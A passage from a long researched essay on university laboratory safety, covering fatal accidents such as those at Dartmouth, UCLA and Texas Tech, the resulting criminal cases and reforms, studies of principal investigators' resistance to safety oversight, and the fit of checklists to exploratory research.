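Wetterhahn's first obvious symptoms appeared five months after the spill, so doctors needed evidence to connect the two. Hair takes up mercury as it grows, so a long strand records past exposure. The mercury level in Wetterhahn's hair rose steeply soon after the August spill and then declined slowly, as expected from a single large dose.

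Dimethylmercury had killed two laboratory assistants in London in the 1860s and a chemist in Czechoslovakia in the 1970s. Chemists knew it was deadly, but they did not know that disposable latex gloves offered almost no protection against it. After Wetterhahn's diagnosis, a laboratory tested several kinds of glove and found that the liquid passed through latex in 15 seconds or less. Safety authorities then recommended wearing a laminated plastic glove under a heavy outer glove, and urged chemists to use a less dangerous reference compound wherever possible.

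The federal workplace safety agency later faulted Dartmouth for its training on gloves. The criticism was partly fair, because the college could have taught people that no glove resists every chemical. But the test that would have shown which glove Wetterhahn needed did not yet exist. Her only practical protection would have been to treat any splash on any glove as an emergency or to avoid the compound.

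### Deaths at Yale, in Beijing and in Nanjing

Other researchers have died from hazards that were much better understood. Michele Dufault, a 22-year-old physics student at Yale, was using a lathe in the chemistry building's machine shop on the night of April 12, 2011. A lathe spins a piece of metal while the operator shapes it with a cutting tool. The machine caught her hair and she died of asphyxiation. She had taken the shop's training course, but she was working alone, so nobody could switch off the lathe for her. Federal inspectors later criticised the university for the lack of guards on the machine, though Yale disputed their findings.

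On December 26, 2018, an explosion killed three graduate students at Beijing Jiaotong University who were researching how to treat polluted water from landfill. City investigators concluded that the students had been mixing magnesium powder with phosphoric acid, which releases hydrogen. A spark from the mixing machine ignited the hydrogen, and the blast set off a second explosion in the magnesium dust. The group had brought roughly a tonne of magnesium powder into the building, in breach of the rules on buying and storing it, and the students were handling this industrial quantity without the safeguards used in industry.

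In October 2021 an explosion in a materials laboratory at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics killed two people and injured nine. The authorities have published much less about this accident, and the details of its cause are not publicly established.

Quantity played a part in several of these accidents. Sangji tripled a reaction that she had run only once, Brown made a batch 100 times the limit, and the Beijing group worked with magnesium by the tonne. The dangers of using larger amounts can be easy to miss because the chemicals and steps stay the same. A full syringe is harder to control than a half-full one, and a larger explosion can sever fingers that a smaller one would only sting. The National Research Council found that even experienced students may not know how to reassess the risk when they change a key part of an experiment.

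### Which accidents would a checklist have prevented?

| Accident | Hazard | Warning missed | Supervision | Written procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth, 1996 | Mercury compound that passes through latex | Earlier deaths from the same compound | The victim led the group | Accepted precautions, followed |
| UCLA, 2008 | Liquid that ignites in air | Inspection, and two students burned | PI in his office upstairs | Supplier's instructions, not followed |
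| Texas Tech, 2010 | Explosive powder | Two near misses | Students did not consult the PIs | None |
| Yale, 2011 | Fast-spinning lathe | None known | Working alone at night | Standard workshop precautions |
| Hawaii, 2016 | Hydrogen and oxygen in one tank | Sparks, a shock and a small explosion | Working alone | Tank intended for air only |
| Beijing, 2018 | Hydrogen and magnesium dust | A tonne of powder in the building | City investigators blamed the project's leader | Storage rules, broken |

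A checklist would have helped most at UCLA and Yale, where experts already knew how to do the job safely. At UCLA it could have required a clamped bottle, a long enough needle, a syringe no more than half full and a fire-resistant coat, and the work should have stopped if any of these conditions was not met. At Yale it could have required the operator to tie back her hair and have someone else in the room. But the supplier of tert-butyllithium had already put much of the advice relevant to UCLA in the box, and the postdoc had not read it. UCLA would also have needed someone to make sure that people used the checklist, as would Beijing, where the group broke existing rules.

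At Texas Tech, a written rule against making more than 100 milligrams without asking a PI might have been enough to protect Brown. He still would not have known how easily a larger, solvent-soaked batch would explode, because nobody had tested that. But the rule would have limited the damage from an explosion, so a cap on quantity is useful even when researchers know little about what they are making.

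The Hawaii accident is harder to classify. An instruction to ground all metal equipment would probably have prevented this spark. But the more important question was whether to store hydrogen and oxygen together at all, and a checklist would have included that question only if its author had already recognised the danger.

Wetterhahn wore gloves, worked in a fume hood and used a small amount of the chemical, so she would have passed any reasonable safety checklist in 1996. No checklist could have specified the right kind of glove, because nobody tested the kind she wore until her accident prompted them to.

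## What changed after the fatal university accidents?

Sheharbano Sangji's death at UCLA led to what was probably the first American criminal case over an accident in a university laboratory. The University of California also tightened its safety rules so sharply that economists could later test whether stricter safety slows research. After this death and the explosion at Texas Tech, federal investigators and the National Research Council recommended changes for universities generally, with mixed results.

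### The criminal cases

In December 2011, almost three years after the fire, the Los Angeles district attorney charged the principal investigator, Patrick Harran, and the regents who govern the University of California. The state's investigator had recommended manslaughter charges, but prosecutors accused both defendants of wilfully breaking workplace safety rules. The regents faced three felony counts, and Harran faced four, with a sentence of up to four and a half years in prison.

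The regents could have been fined millions of dollars if convicted, but in July 2012 prosecutors dropped the charges in exchange for a 38-page agreement, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *UC regents dropped from deadly lab accident case*. The regents accepted responsibility for the conditions in Harran's laboratory and promised to fund a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name. They also agreed to a safety programme for the chemistry and biochemistry departments on every campus. Much of this programme required the university to follow the same laws it was accused of breaking, according to a news report reposted by Chemjobber (2012), a chemistry blog.

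In June 2014 Harran and the prosecutors made a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the charges would be dropped if he met its conditions for five years. He had to do 800 hours of community service in UCLA's hospital system, teach summer chemistry courses for inner-city students, talk to new UCLA students about laboratory safety and pay $10,000 to a burn centre. His laboratory also had to avoid further serious safety violations. He did not plead guilty, but according to UCLA, he acknowledged his role as Sangji's supervisor, and he and the university agreed not to deny responsibility for the conditions in the laboratory.

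A judge ended the agreement nine months early, in September 2018, after Harran's lawyer argued that he had done everything required of him. Prosecutors objected. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that Sangji's family, who had planned to speak at the final hearing, learned of the decision five days later. They had long seen the deal as little more than "a slap on the wrist".

No court ruled on whether Harran or the university had committed a crime, so the case did not establish how much training and supervision the law requires. It did show other professors that a prosecutor might charge them after a death in their laboratory.

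Harran also lost a professional honour. In November 2015 UCLA announced that the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, had chosen him as a fellow. Sangji's siblings wrote to the society's president on December 9, according to Chemistry World's *Society reverses nomination of UCLA's Harran as fellow*. On December 18 the society's council approved a new review, and four days later the society announced that its chemistry section had voted not to proceed with the nomination. In the statement, reproduced in Chemjobber's *AAAS Chemistry Section Will Not Proceed with Nomination of Patrick Harran* (2015), the society explained that members of the reviewing committee had only recently become aware of the case, which had been in the news for almost seven years.

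Neal Langerman, a former chair of the American Chemical Society's safety division, thought the decision would affect every scientist who hoped for national recognition. But such penalties are rare. In 2020 Ménard and Trant knew of no principal investigator who had lost a job or funding because of a poor safety record. Trant told the Chemical Institute of Canada that funders impose stiff penalties for other kinds of misconduct. He took this to mean that scientists consider lying about data "a worse crime than being negligent with the lives of others".

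### What the University of California did

UCLA began to change long before prosecutors filed charges. Within 30 days, a team of experts had inspected more than 300 laboratories, storerooms and workshops in the chemistry department. Attendance at safety classes rose from about 6,000 in 2008 to 13,000 in 2009 and almost 22,000 in 2012. Inspections rose from about 1,100 in 2008 to 4,500 in 2012, and from 2010 some were unannounced.

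Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023) compiled this history in *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* and interviewed safety staff at UCLA and UC Davis. At Davis, training and inspections did not increase significantly until after the 2012 settlement. UCLA therefore seems to have reacted mainly to the death and the investigation that followed, while Davis, where nobody had died, made its largest changes only after prosecutors forced an agreement on the whole university.

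UCLA expanded its requirement for written procedures to about 1,000 chemicals. Researchers found this burdensome, especially at first, when they had to fill in a paper form for every hazardous substance. They also objected to the first draft of new policies on training and protective equipment, and the National Research Council reported that the university had to rework it to make it practical for laboratories. UCLA also made compliance easier by paying for protective equipment centrally and introducing digital tools for tracking chemicals and for training.

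The figures for classes and inspections measure UCLA's effort, not whether fewer people got hurt. Training may do less than its organisers hope. Ménard and Trant found only one study that measured the effects of specific safety sessions on students. The students reported knowing and caring more about safety, but their behaviour did not become safer.

### Did stricter safety slow research down?

Many scientists see safety rules as a tax on their research. Galasso and colleagues tested this belief, starting from a simple model of a principal investigator who divides effort between research (r) and safety (s). The investigator's benefit is r − δ(1 − s), where δ is the personal cost of accidents, including any legal liability. The cost of the two kinds of effort is:

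C = r²/2 + s²/2 + ρrs

The last term describes how the two kinds of effort affect each other. If ρ is positive, safety work makes research harder, for example by taking up time. If ρ is negative, safety work makes research easier, perhaps because the group has fewer interruptions and attracts better recruits. The investigator gets the most net benefit by choosing r = 1 − ρs. When a university forces s up, research therefore falls if ρ is positive, rises if it is negative and stays the same if it is zero.

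To find out which was true, the team studied chemistry laboratories at the University of California between 2004 and 2017. It compared 512 "wet" laboratories, which handle chemicals or biological material, with 80 "dry" ones, which do theory and computation. The new rules hardly affected the dry laboratories, so the team could use their output to estimate what the wet laboratories would have published without the rules, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

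Dry laboratories published about 6.3 papers a year up to 2008 and 9.2 a year afterwards. Wet laboratories started out 0.3 papers behind, so they would have reached about 8.9 if the gap had stayed the same. The team estimated that they fell short of this by 0.28 papers a year, or 3 percent, which was too small to distinguish from chance. An earlier study found that the unexpected loss of laboratory equipment cut publications by about 15 percent. The number of most-cited papers did not decline significantly either. Output dipped slightly between 2012 and 2015 and then recovered. Laboratories may have needed time to get used to the rules, but the dip could also be due to chance.

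The team also examined which chemicals UCLA's papers mentioned. Wet laboratories as a whole mentioned dangerous compounds as often as before, relative to dry ones. But the eight laboratories that had relied on them most published about 1.2 fewer papers a year involving dangerous compounds than the other 34 wet laboratories in the comparison. The drop mostly involved flammable chemicals and faded after 2015. These eight laboratories also cut back on dangerous compounds that no UCLA laboratory had mentioned before, and their most hazardous work became more similar to their work before the accident.

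This caution probably made the laboratories safer, because researchers are more likely to misjudge a dangerous substance that nobody around them has handled. It may also have harmed the science in a way that publication counts don't measure, since a group that replaces a risky new project with a variation on an old one can publish just as many papers.

The study gives good evidence against a large loss of output, but Galasso and colleagues could not tell whether safety work had no effect on research or whether its harms and benefits cancelled out. They thought the second more likely. They also could not separate the effect of the rules from that of professors' fear of liability, since both increased after the accident. The team had no funding figures for individual laboratories, so extra money for wet laboratories could have hidden a loss, although these laboratories did not grow relative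 to the dry ones. The sample left out laboratories that published little or lasted less than three years, and these may have had the most trouble adapting to the rules.

The team found no drop in output at other American universities either. This is weaker evidence, because the settlement did not bind them and many may have changed much less. The findings on dangerous compounds come from only eight laboratories at one campus, and a paper may mention a compound that the laboratory never handled.

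### What became of the official recommendations

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the Texas Tech explosion, can recommend changes but not order them. It announced four recommendations in *CSB Releases Investigation into 2010 Texas Tech Laboratory Accident* (2011). The board asked Texas Tech to extend its chemical safety plan to physical hazards such as explosions, and to set up a system for reporting accidents and near misses. It asked the American Chemical Society to write guidance on assessing hazards in research laboratories. It also asked the federal workplace safety agency to remind universities that they must control physical hazards as well as toxic ones.

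The U.S. Chemical Safety Board closed at least three of the four recommendations in 2015 as carried out. Texas Tech had issued a new plan in January 2013 that covered explosive materials, and everyone working in its laboratories had to complete training on it. In 2014 the university opened an online system for reporting near misses and unsafe conditions anonymously, according to the board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. A new assistant vice president was responsible for getting the problems fixed.

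In 2015, the American Chemical Society published a guide that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board judged to go beyond what the Board had asked for. The guide describes five ways to assess hazards and gives examples of changes to an experiment that should prompt a new assessment. At Texas Tech, the students had gone from batches of less than 300 milligrams to one of about ten grams without a new assessment.

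These are improvements on what Texas Tech had in 2010, but the board closed the recommendations because the plan, the reporting system and the guide existed, not because accidents had become rarer.

In *Safe Science* (2014), the National Research Council went further, recommending that universities consider safety when deciding on professors' promotion, tenure and pay, and take on only research they had the resources to do safely. It also wanted researchers to analyse the hazards of each experiment in their notebooks before starting. The council asked the American Chemical Society and three associations of universities to run a shared, anonymous system for reporting accidents and near misses, so that students could learn from mistakes made elsewhere.

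One of those associations, APLU, which represents public universities, responded with a guide of 20 recommendations but left each university to decide how to use them. The American Chemical Society made safety one of its core values and, from 2017, required authors in its journals to warn readers about hazards "as appropriate", though authors and reviewers still decide what is appropriate. Before then, only 8 percent of 726 chemistry journals required any safety information, according to a survey cited by Ménard and Trant.

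By 2020, Ménard and Trant had found no central database of university accidents and no action on proposals to make promotion, funding and prizes depend on a professor's safety record. Institutions had more success with recommendations they could carry out by writing a document or setting up a website. They made little progress on those that would have affected professors' careers or required universities to share embarrassing information.

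Funders could have pressed universities to improve safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board noted that the agency funding the Texas Tech research had set no safety conditions specific to the work until after the explosion. The Board encouraged funders to check a university's safety systems before awarding grants. But Trant knew of nobody whose safety record had hurt their eligibility for grants.

### Are university laboratories more dangerous than industrial ones?

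People who want universities to change often hold up industry as the model. The best evidence for this comes from a 2016 survey by Schröder and colleagues, who asked researchers in universities, government and industry about their habits. Ménard and Trant summarise the results:

| Researchers who said that they | Universities | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before experiments | 18% | 36% | 43% |
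| Consistently wear a lab coat | 66% | 73% | 87% |
| Consistently wear eye protection | 61% | 76% | 83% |

University researchers came last on all three measures. A quarter of all researchers surveyed had no training in the specific hazard they worked with. Only 26 percent of university researchers had received safety training within 30 days of starting experiments. Even so, more than 90 percent of all researchers surveyed considered their laboratory a safe place to work.

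The survey relied on researchers' descriptions of their own behaviour, so they may have overstated how often they followed well-known rules such as wearing goggles. Industrial researchers may exaggerate more than academics, because admitting to a lapse could get them into trouble with their employer. But the gap in risk assessment is so large that exaggeration is unlikely to explain all of it. Even in industry, more than half of researchers did not report assessing risks. The National Research Council also found that many industrial laboratories had room to improve.

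The survey shows that university researchers probably take fewer precautions, but not that they get injured more often. AIChE's *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia*, written by chemical engineers at the University of Virginia, states that university laboratories have fewer serious accidents and deaths than the chemical industry. It attributes this to smaller experiments, fewer people and less continuous work. But the chemical industry includes large plants, so this does not show how universities compare with companies' research laboratories.

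A fair comparison would count injuries per hour of similar work in both settings, but nobody has those figures for universities. The only proper study of accidents across several institutions that Ménard and Trant could find covered 574 accidents in Colorado between 1966 and 1984, and nobody has repeated it. Four-fifths of the accidents happened in teaching laboratories, and many involved techniques that chemists no longer use.

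Deaths are better documented than injuries but too rare to be of much help in measuring safety. Ménard and Trant estimate that American universities have around 10,000 chemistry research groups. The three deaths in the federal count from 2001 to 2018, which is incomplete, would then amount to about one for every 57,000 years of work by a single group. Few companies have enough laboratories to tell whether their own rate is higher or lower.

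Ménard and Trant found no evidence of fundamental change in the ten years after Sangji's death. But there is so little data that an improvement would not have shown up clearly. Their review is a better reason to collect data than to believe that university laboratories are as dangerous as they were in 2008.

### Why universities struggle to copy industry

Some of industry's practices are simple, such as collecting reports of near misses and using them to decide what to fix. Many companies start meetings with a "safety moment", a short talk about a recent accident or hazard. Companies also forbid people to work alone in a laboratory, according to Galasso and colleagues. By contrast, in a 2010 American Chemical Society survey, 70.5 percent of faculty and 52.1 percent of graduate students worked alone in the laboratory at least occasionally.

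Such practices are easier to enforce in a company because it has a clear chain of command. Ménard pointed out to the Chemical Institute of Canada that a university professor who learns of an accident from a student has much more freedom to decide whether to tell anyone else. Discipline is also harder for universities. In *One major incident away*, Johnson reported that some experts want stricter penalties in universities, but that these may not be appropriate for students. Expelling a careless student may end a career before it has started, which is a harsher penalty than dismissal from a job.

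Cost can also discourage precautions. In some universities, principal investigators pay for protective equipment and waste disposal out of their research grants, which leaves less money for experiments. The National Research Council recommended that universities pay for both, as UCLA began to do for protective equipment.

The University of Virginia's chemical engineering department shows that universities can copy industry's safety practices, but that the results fade easily. The department started a safety programme more than 30 years ago, after a potentially serious incident involving a graduate student working alone with toxic chemicals. Its industrial advisers had urged it to act. It wrote a safety manual, held a compulsory seminar every year and set up a committee to inspect laboratories. The chemical company DuPont funded an annual $1,000 prize for students who improved safety.

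The professors behind the programme gradually retired or moved on, and their successors had other priorities. Meanwhile, the department grew from eight professors to more than 20 in seven years and moved into new kinds of research. The manual did not adequately cover the new hazards, such as lasers and infectious materials, and no major accident had prompted anyone to update it.

The department then hired a retired executive with more than 30 years' experience of hazardous oil and gas operations. In 2019 it began opening seminars with safety moments. It also revised the manual after consulting every professor about the hazards in their laboratory, and put up codes that people could scan with a phone to report an incident. Reports rose from about three a year to three to five a month. The department considered this a major improvement, and better reporting, rather than more incidents, probably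 explains such a sudden jump.

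## Why do senior scientists resist safety oversight?

Safety manuals and reporting systems work only if professors cooperate. Research on universities has repeatedly found that most academics follow most outside rules most of the time. Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey (2022) studied the exceptions in *Rank Has Its Privileges*, asking whether principal investigators with more status and money were more likely to break safety rules, and to keep breaking them after inspectors pointed out the problem.

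### Which laboratories broke the most rules?

The data came from a large research university in the eastern United States, where safety staff inspected each laboratory twice a year, recorded every violation and told the PI what to fix. Between 2006 and 2010 they recorded 5,057 violations in 236 laboratories across nine departments. Each laboratory had the same inspection team throughout, and all the teams used the same form, so changes in inspectors or forms cannot explain the results. Tenured professors ran 182 of the laboratories, and PIs without tenure ran the other 54.

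Basbug and colleagues expected tenured PIs to have more violations, because the university has little power over them. The opposite was also plausible, since PIs without tenure are under heavy pressure to publish and might neglect safety. The team also expected more violations from PIs with more research funding, because the university depends on them for money and prestige. The average record listed 6.6 violations, and the main differences were as follows:

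| Comparison | Difference in violations per record | Chance of a gap this large if there were no real difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured and untenured PIs | 2.3 more with tenure | Under 1% |
| The same, allowing for age, department, laboratory size, publications and other factors | 2.9 more with tenure | Under 5% |
| The same, also allowing for funding | 0.8 fewer with tenure | Over 10% |
| PIs with twice as much funding, allowing for the same factors | 0.5 more | Under 5% |
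| One laboratory when its funding doubles | 0.6 more | 5–10% |
| One laboratory when its funding is in the top 5% rather than the bottom half | 5.6 more | Under 1% |

Tenure seemed to matter until Basbug and colleagues took funding into account. Tenured PIs generally had more money, and among PIs with similar funding, those with tenure did not have significantly more violations than the rest. This does not rule out an effect of tenure, because missing data had cut the sample for this comparison to 153 laboratories and the estimate was very imprecise. Tenured PIs could have had anything from about six fewer violations to four more. The team still lists tenure among its significant findings, but it is significant only in the models that leave out funding.

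The evidence on funding is better, but not conclusive. Comparing different laboratories can mislead, because a well-funded group may do more hazardous work. So the team also compared each laboratory with itself in years when it had more or less money. The effect was about as large as in the comparison between laboratories, but only marginally significant.

The figure of 5.6 violations for the top 5 percent comes from the same method and is based on how a laboratory's violations changed as its funding rank rose. Few laboratories can have climbed from the bottom half to the top 5 percent within five years, so the estimate probably combines many smaller moves. Its plausible range is about 1.5 to 9.7 violations.

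These comparisons over time controlled for the number of papers a PI published but not for the number of people in the laboratory. A PI who wins a large grant usually hires more people, and a larger laboratory could have more violations even if the PI cares about safety as much as before. Funding alone explained only about 4 percent of the variation in violations, so plenty of well-funded laboratories had good records. Basbug and colleagues describe the PIs who ignored inspectors as a small minority.

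A high violation count does not necessarily mean that a laboratory is dangerous. An untidy bench and a broken fume hood each counted as one violation, and nobody tested whether laboratories with more violations had more accidents. *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* (Huising and Silbey, 2013) reports that the inspection at UCLA before Sheharbano Sangji's fatal accident produced 31 findings. About half concerned problems such as missing signs, poor waste tags and absent first aid equipment. The findings also included missing lab coats and more flammable liquid than the rules allowed, which a simple count would treat as no worse than a missing sign.

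### Deny, dispute, delegate

Violation records don't show why a PI fails to act, so Basbug and colleagues also drew on 105 interviews with the university's safety staff. They identified three ways senior PIs avoid dealing with a violation.

Some PIs deny that the rules have anything to do with safety. One laboratory had the same violations for several years. When the department's safety committee stepped in, the PI said he had been getting the reports but "didn't think they were important".

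Others accept that a rule exists but dispute the finding, arguing that the containers hold little waste or that the experiment doesn't call for a lab coat. One professor wrote a long email insisting that the problems an inspector had listed did not exist in his laboratory. The inspector called the email "a little bit vicious".

PIs who can do neither often delegate fixing the problem to a student or employee and take no further part in it. Delegation can be sensible, since a professor cannot label every bottle. But the person who gets the job may lack the authority to change how colleagues work, or may not care either. One professor with a prestigious chair left safety to a laboratory manager, who made safety training his lowest priority.

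The interviews give only the inspectors' side. Basbug and colleagues did not observe how PIs responded, so they could not say how common each response was. When an inspector remembers a PI being in denial, the PI may have reasonably judged that a particular rule was trivial.

Safety staff usually began with reminders and explanations. These had some effect on the PI who had ignored his reports for years. Under pressure from the committee, he started asking why the rules existed, though his laboratory still needed prodding. If persuasion failed, staff threatened to involve the department head or the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Sometimes they gave up and fixed the problem themselves.

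One department head never took his annual online safety training, so a coordinator sat next to him while he did it. Over two hours, the professor commented on the text, learned some things about chemical waste and suggested better ways to handle biological waste. Staff could not do this for every professor, but they only needed to do it for the few who refused.

After two or three failed inspections, the university sent the PI a letter as a last resort, warning that it would close the laboratory if the next inspection found any problems and that it would have to tell any federal agency funding the work. Staff said this always worked. But when Basbug and colleagues searched the records, they found that the university had closed laboratories only for financial misconduct or scientific fraud, never for safety violations.

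Principal investigators may have believed the threat because the university had shown that it could stop a professor's research. They may also have realised that the dispute was no longer with an inspector they could ignore. Either way, the threat came only after the laboratory had failed at least two inspections.

### How one university wrote its penalties

Huising and Silbey saw how hard it was to agree on penalties. They spent six years observing a private research university, which they call Eastern University, after an EPA inspection found more than 3,000 violations there. The EPA and the university considered all but one minor, and the agency was more worried that it could not tell who was responsible for what. Some laboratories were models of good practice, while others had caused no spills or accidents but could not show how they prevented them.

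Huising and Silbey give several reasons why laboratories are hard to govern. Professors have high status, outsiders often cannot follow their work, and university policy is only loosely connected to what happens at the bench. A university also has two systems of authority. Professors govern themselves by discussion and consent, while administrative staff work in an ordinary hierarchy. Safety officers belong to the hierarchy, which helps explain why they cannot give professors orders.

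In a court-approved settlement, Eastern agreed to build a safety management system and specify the penalties for breaking its rules. The EPA normally allows six to twelve months for this kind of agreement but gave Eastern five years. The description of the penalties grew from two pages in the first draft to twelve in the final version, after hundreds of hours of negotiation among academic leaders, the university's lawyer, safety staff, laboratory managers and professors.

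The document sorts incidents by severity. A minor one, such as an unlabelled jar, leads to a conversation, an oral warning or retraining. A moderately serious one can lead to a written warning or a temporary halt to the work. For a very serious incident, a scientist can be barred from buying hazardous materials or lose their research funds, laboratory or job.

Much of the added text gave departments discretion. No incident would carry a "mandatory sentence", and each department could set its own precedents. The university's lawyer worried that the exceptions would "gobble up the rule".

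Scientists particularly wanted to keep minor incidents off the record. They feared that an automatic system would turn small lapses into serious charges. A committee member objected that one person could get five oral warnings from five people for the same problem without anyone knowing it was a repeat offence. The scientists won, so staff would make no written record of a minor incident unless an official inspection found it, and the results of each laboratory's weekly self-inspection would stay out of the database.

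Eastern faced a dilemma, because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes, as the CDC's advisers had found. But Eastern also gave up the information it would need to spot a laboratory gradually becoming careless. A confidential record used only for learning might have provided that information without making people afraid to report mistakes.

One committee member, who looked after facilities at a research centre, half-jokingly described how a complaint would travel. A safety representative would go to the PI, who would say "don't bother me". The representative would then enlist the department's safety coordinator, and then the department head, and get the same answer each time. Finally, the complaint would reach the department's "all powerful" safety committee. Huising and Silbey took this description as ironic, because the committee consisted of professors who did not want to be bothered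 either.

Eastern did occasionally act. Its head of radiation protection recalled three cases reaching the university-wide committee in more than 25 years. In one unusually clear case, a scientist had broken the rules on purpose and admitted it in an email, and the university's president recommended dismissal.

Not every professor paid attention to the new system. Safety staff went from office to office asking professors to sign a list of their responsibilities. Before the final audit, the staff held a practice audit and chose professors who were likely to do badly, partly to make the real auditors less likely to interview them. Eastern passed the final audit, and the auditors judged the system well designed but found that many professors knew little about it.

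Eastern became safer mainly because support staff worked around the uncooperative professors, monitoring their laboratories and dealing with problems. Huising and Silbey ask in their abstract whether this arrangement may "paradoxically create an effective margin of safety". It probably protects against visible problems, such as unlabelled waste, but much less against dangers in the procedure itself, such as the one that killed Sangji.

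PIs also had a grievance against the university. Many recurring violations involved broken fume hoods, eyewash stations that did not work, or too little space. Repairs depended on the university's notoriously slow facilities office, and to the professors, the staff seemed to be the ones saying "don't bother me". Laboratories often became crowded because a scientist had won funding for more work than the building had room for. Crowding may explain some of the extra violations in well-funded laboratories, and the university was partly to blame for those.

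There is less evidence from other universities. The main studies of this subject may not be independent, because Silbey co-wrote them and the unnamed university in the inspection study closely resembles Eastern. But a participant in a journal club on laboratory safety recognised the problem from Texas Tech, commenting in the club's notes on Huising's *Constructing Consequences for non-compliance* that before the 2010 explosion there, "individual oversight often meant no oversight".

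### Does contact with inspectors help?

Like professors, some people in other jobs look down on inspectors. *Governing Inside the Organization* (Gray and Silbey, 2014) compared university laboratories with trucking and a Canadian factory that made steel and car parts. The researchers interviewed 281 people in universities and 158 truck drivers, and Gray spent five months as a production worker in the factory. They found that people saw regulators as a threat, an ally or an obstacle, depending on their own expertise, their independence and how much contact they had with regulators.

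Professors had plenty of expertise and independence but rarely met a regulator, and they saw regulators as obstacles. Experienced truck drivers similarly lacked respect for inspectors who did not know what happened on the road. Safety staff at Eastern also had expertise, but they met the EPA's lawyers often and came to treat them as allies who could suggest what had worked elsewhere. Laboratory technicians had little independence and saw inspectors as a threat.

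Contact with regulators helps to explain why people in the same organisation viewed them differently. Eastern's safety staff joked with the EPA's lawyers about arrogant professors, while the university's attorney, who seldom spoke to those lawyers outside formal reports, treated them as the enemy. At a seminar covered in The Regulatory Review's *How Do Industry Insiders View Regulations?* (2012), Silbey argued that people's approach to rules depends on how much contact they have with the officials who enforce them.

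Making professors fear inspectors would not necessarily make laboratories safer. Some laboratory workers at Eastern cleaned so frantically before an inspection that they poured incompatible waste chemicals into one container. The mixtures gave off noxious fumes and sometimes caused small explosions. In the Canadian factory, managers put the safety guards back on the machines for visitors and took them off the next day.

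More meetings might not solve the problem. People who already respect regulators may be more willing to talk to them, and Gray and Silbey present the link between attitudes and compliance as a hypothesis for others to test. Regulators also have to understand the work they regulate. After the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, government inspectors admitted that they did not understand parts of the drilling process and had to trust the companies. Inspectors who get too friendly with the people they inspect may also start to protect them.

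### The case for leaving scientists alone

Some of the arguments PIs make against oversight are good. Academic freedom usually means that scholars can choose their questions and publish their answers without interference, but scientists often extend it to how they run their laboratories. Huising and Silbey acknowledge that universities benefit from loose control, because each group can adapt to its own work and a failure in one does not damage the whole institution. Funders may also want researchers to have this freedom. The contract for the explosives research at Texas Tech was intended to give the university "maximum scientific freedom" within the programme's aims and federal rules, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Case Study*.

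Principal investigators have the strongest claim to autonomy over the science, including which questions to study. They have a much weaker claim to decide how much danger other people should face in answering those questions, especially students and other trainees who depend on them for a career.

PIs also object that the people who write the rules do not know the work. Scientists told Gray and Silbey that the regulations were meant for factories, not laboratories. A chemist pointed out that nobody knows the hazards of a substance his group has just created. He also argued that chemists respect hazards more because they understand why a substance is corrosive or causes cancer.

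Some rules were also hard to interpret. One required caps on all waste jars, but a scientist explained that a tightly capped jar of acid could explode. He also asked whether a laboratory with caps on 72 of its 75 jars was breaking the rule. A good inspector could probably have settled both points in a few minutes, but professors rarely spoke to inspectors.

The argument from expertise has a weakness even if such rules do not suit exploratory research. A PI who knows little about the hazards of a new substance has a reason to seek more scrutiny, even from someone who knows less chemistry. A PI may also know why a chemical is dangerous without knowing how a student handles it.

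Some evidence suggests that scientists use their judgement well. In *Why is Regulatory Compliance So Difficult?* (2022), a talk to the American Chemical Society that drew partly on Evans and Silbey (2021), *Co-Opting Regulation*, Silbey sorted 33 safety practices that researchers had observed in laboratories. Scientists consistently followed 15, including the rules on radioactive materials. Another nine were precautions that scientists had developed themselves without any legal requirement, such as limiting harmful vapours.

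They followed six more rules case by case, including the one on wearing lab coats. They complied only for show with the last three, which covered storing misplaced chemicals, keeping corridors clear and leaving 18 inches of space below the ceiling.

Scientists were most careful when a lapse could harm people and the environment and also spoil an experiment or damage trust between colleagues. One laboratory member was angry that someone had left a radioactive spill without signing the logbook. They said that contact with the spill would cause a burn at most, but that a person so careless about hygiene might be careless about other things too.

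These findings only partly support the PIs. The scientists were not reckless, and they often did more than the law required. But they tended to neglect precautions that did not benefit their research. For example, a blocked corridor could trap people in a fire, but it will not contaminate a cell culture. Outside oversight is most useful for hazards like this, which a good scientist has no professional reason to notice.

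Lost time is the most common complaint and the hardest to assess. Safety staff can give PIs unnecessary administrative work. Gray and Silbey describe a professor who lifted a cracked floor tile in his office, found asbestos and called the safety office. He then threw the safety staff out because he had meetings in the room. The staff decided to seal the room for a week, but an administrator sent in the university's maintenance workers instead. They sealed the floor that afternoon and repaired it the next day. The safety staff's plan would have kept the professor out of his office for a week, but he had put his meetings ahead of a known hazard.

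Stricter safety rules seem to hinder research as a whole less than many scientists fear. Galasso and colleagues found no significant fall in publications after the University of California tightened its rules.

Basbug and colleagues favour what they call pragmatic regulation, in which safety staff work out with each laboratory how to apply the rules to its work. This answers the PIs' best objection, because it uses their knowledge, and it gives them the contact with safety staff that they usually lack. It does not help when a PI refuses to cooperate. Staff at the university said they could get results in those cases only with the support of other professors, who have the standing to criticise a colleague. Huising and Silbey expect similar pockets of privilege wherever an organisation depends on a few experts, which could include an AI company that fears losing its best researchers.

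## Why do checklists fit exploratory research badly?

Scientists who say that safety rules do not suit their work are sometimes just protecting their independence, but they may also be right, because much safety advice comes from workplaces that repeat the same tasks. The best-known example is the checklist, which pilots made famous and on which surgeons have since produced some of the best evidence.

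### What a checklist needs

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Among other things, staff confirm who the patient is and where to operate, ask about allergies, and count the sponges and needles so that none stays inside the patient.

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals around the world and published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2009. They compared about 3,700 patients who had surgery before the hospitals adopted it with almost 4,000 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the complication rate from 11 to 7 percent. The trial had no control group, so other improvements made at the same time could explain part of the drop. Staff may also have been more careful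 because they knew researchers were watching.

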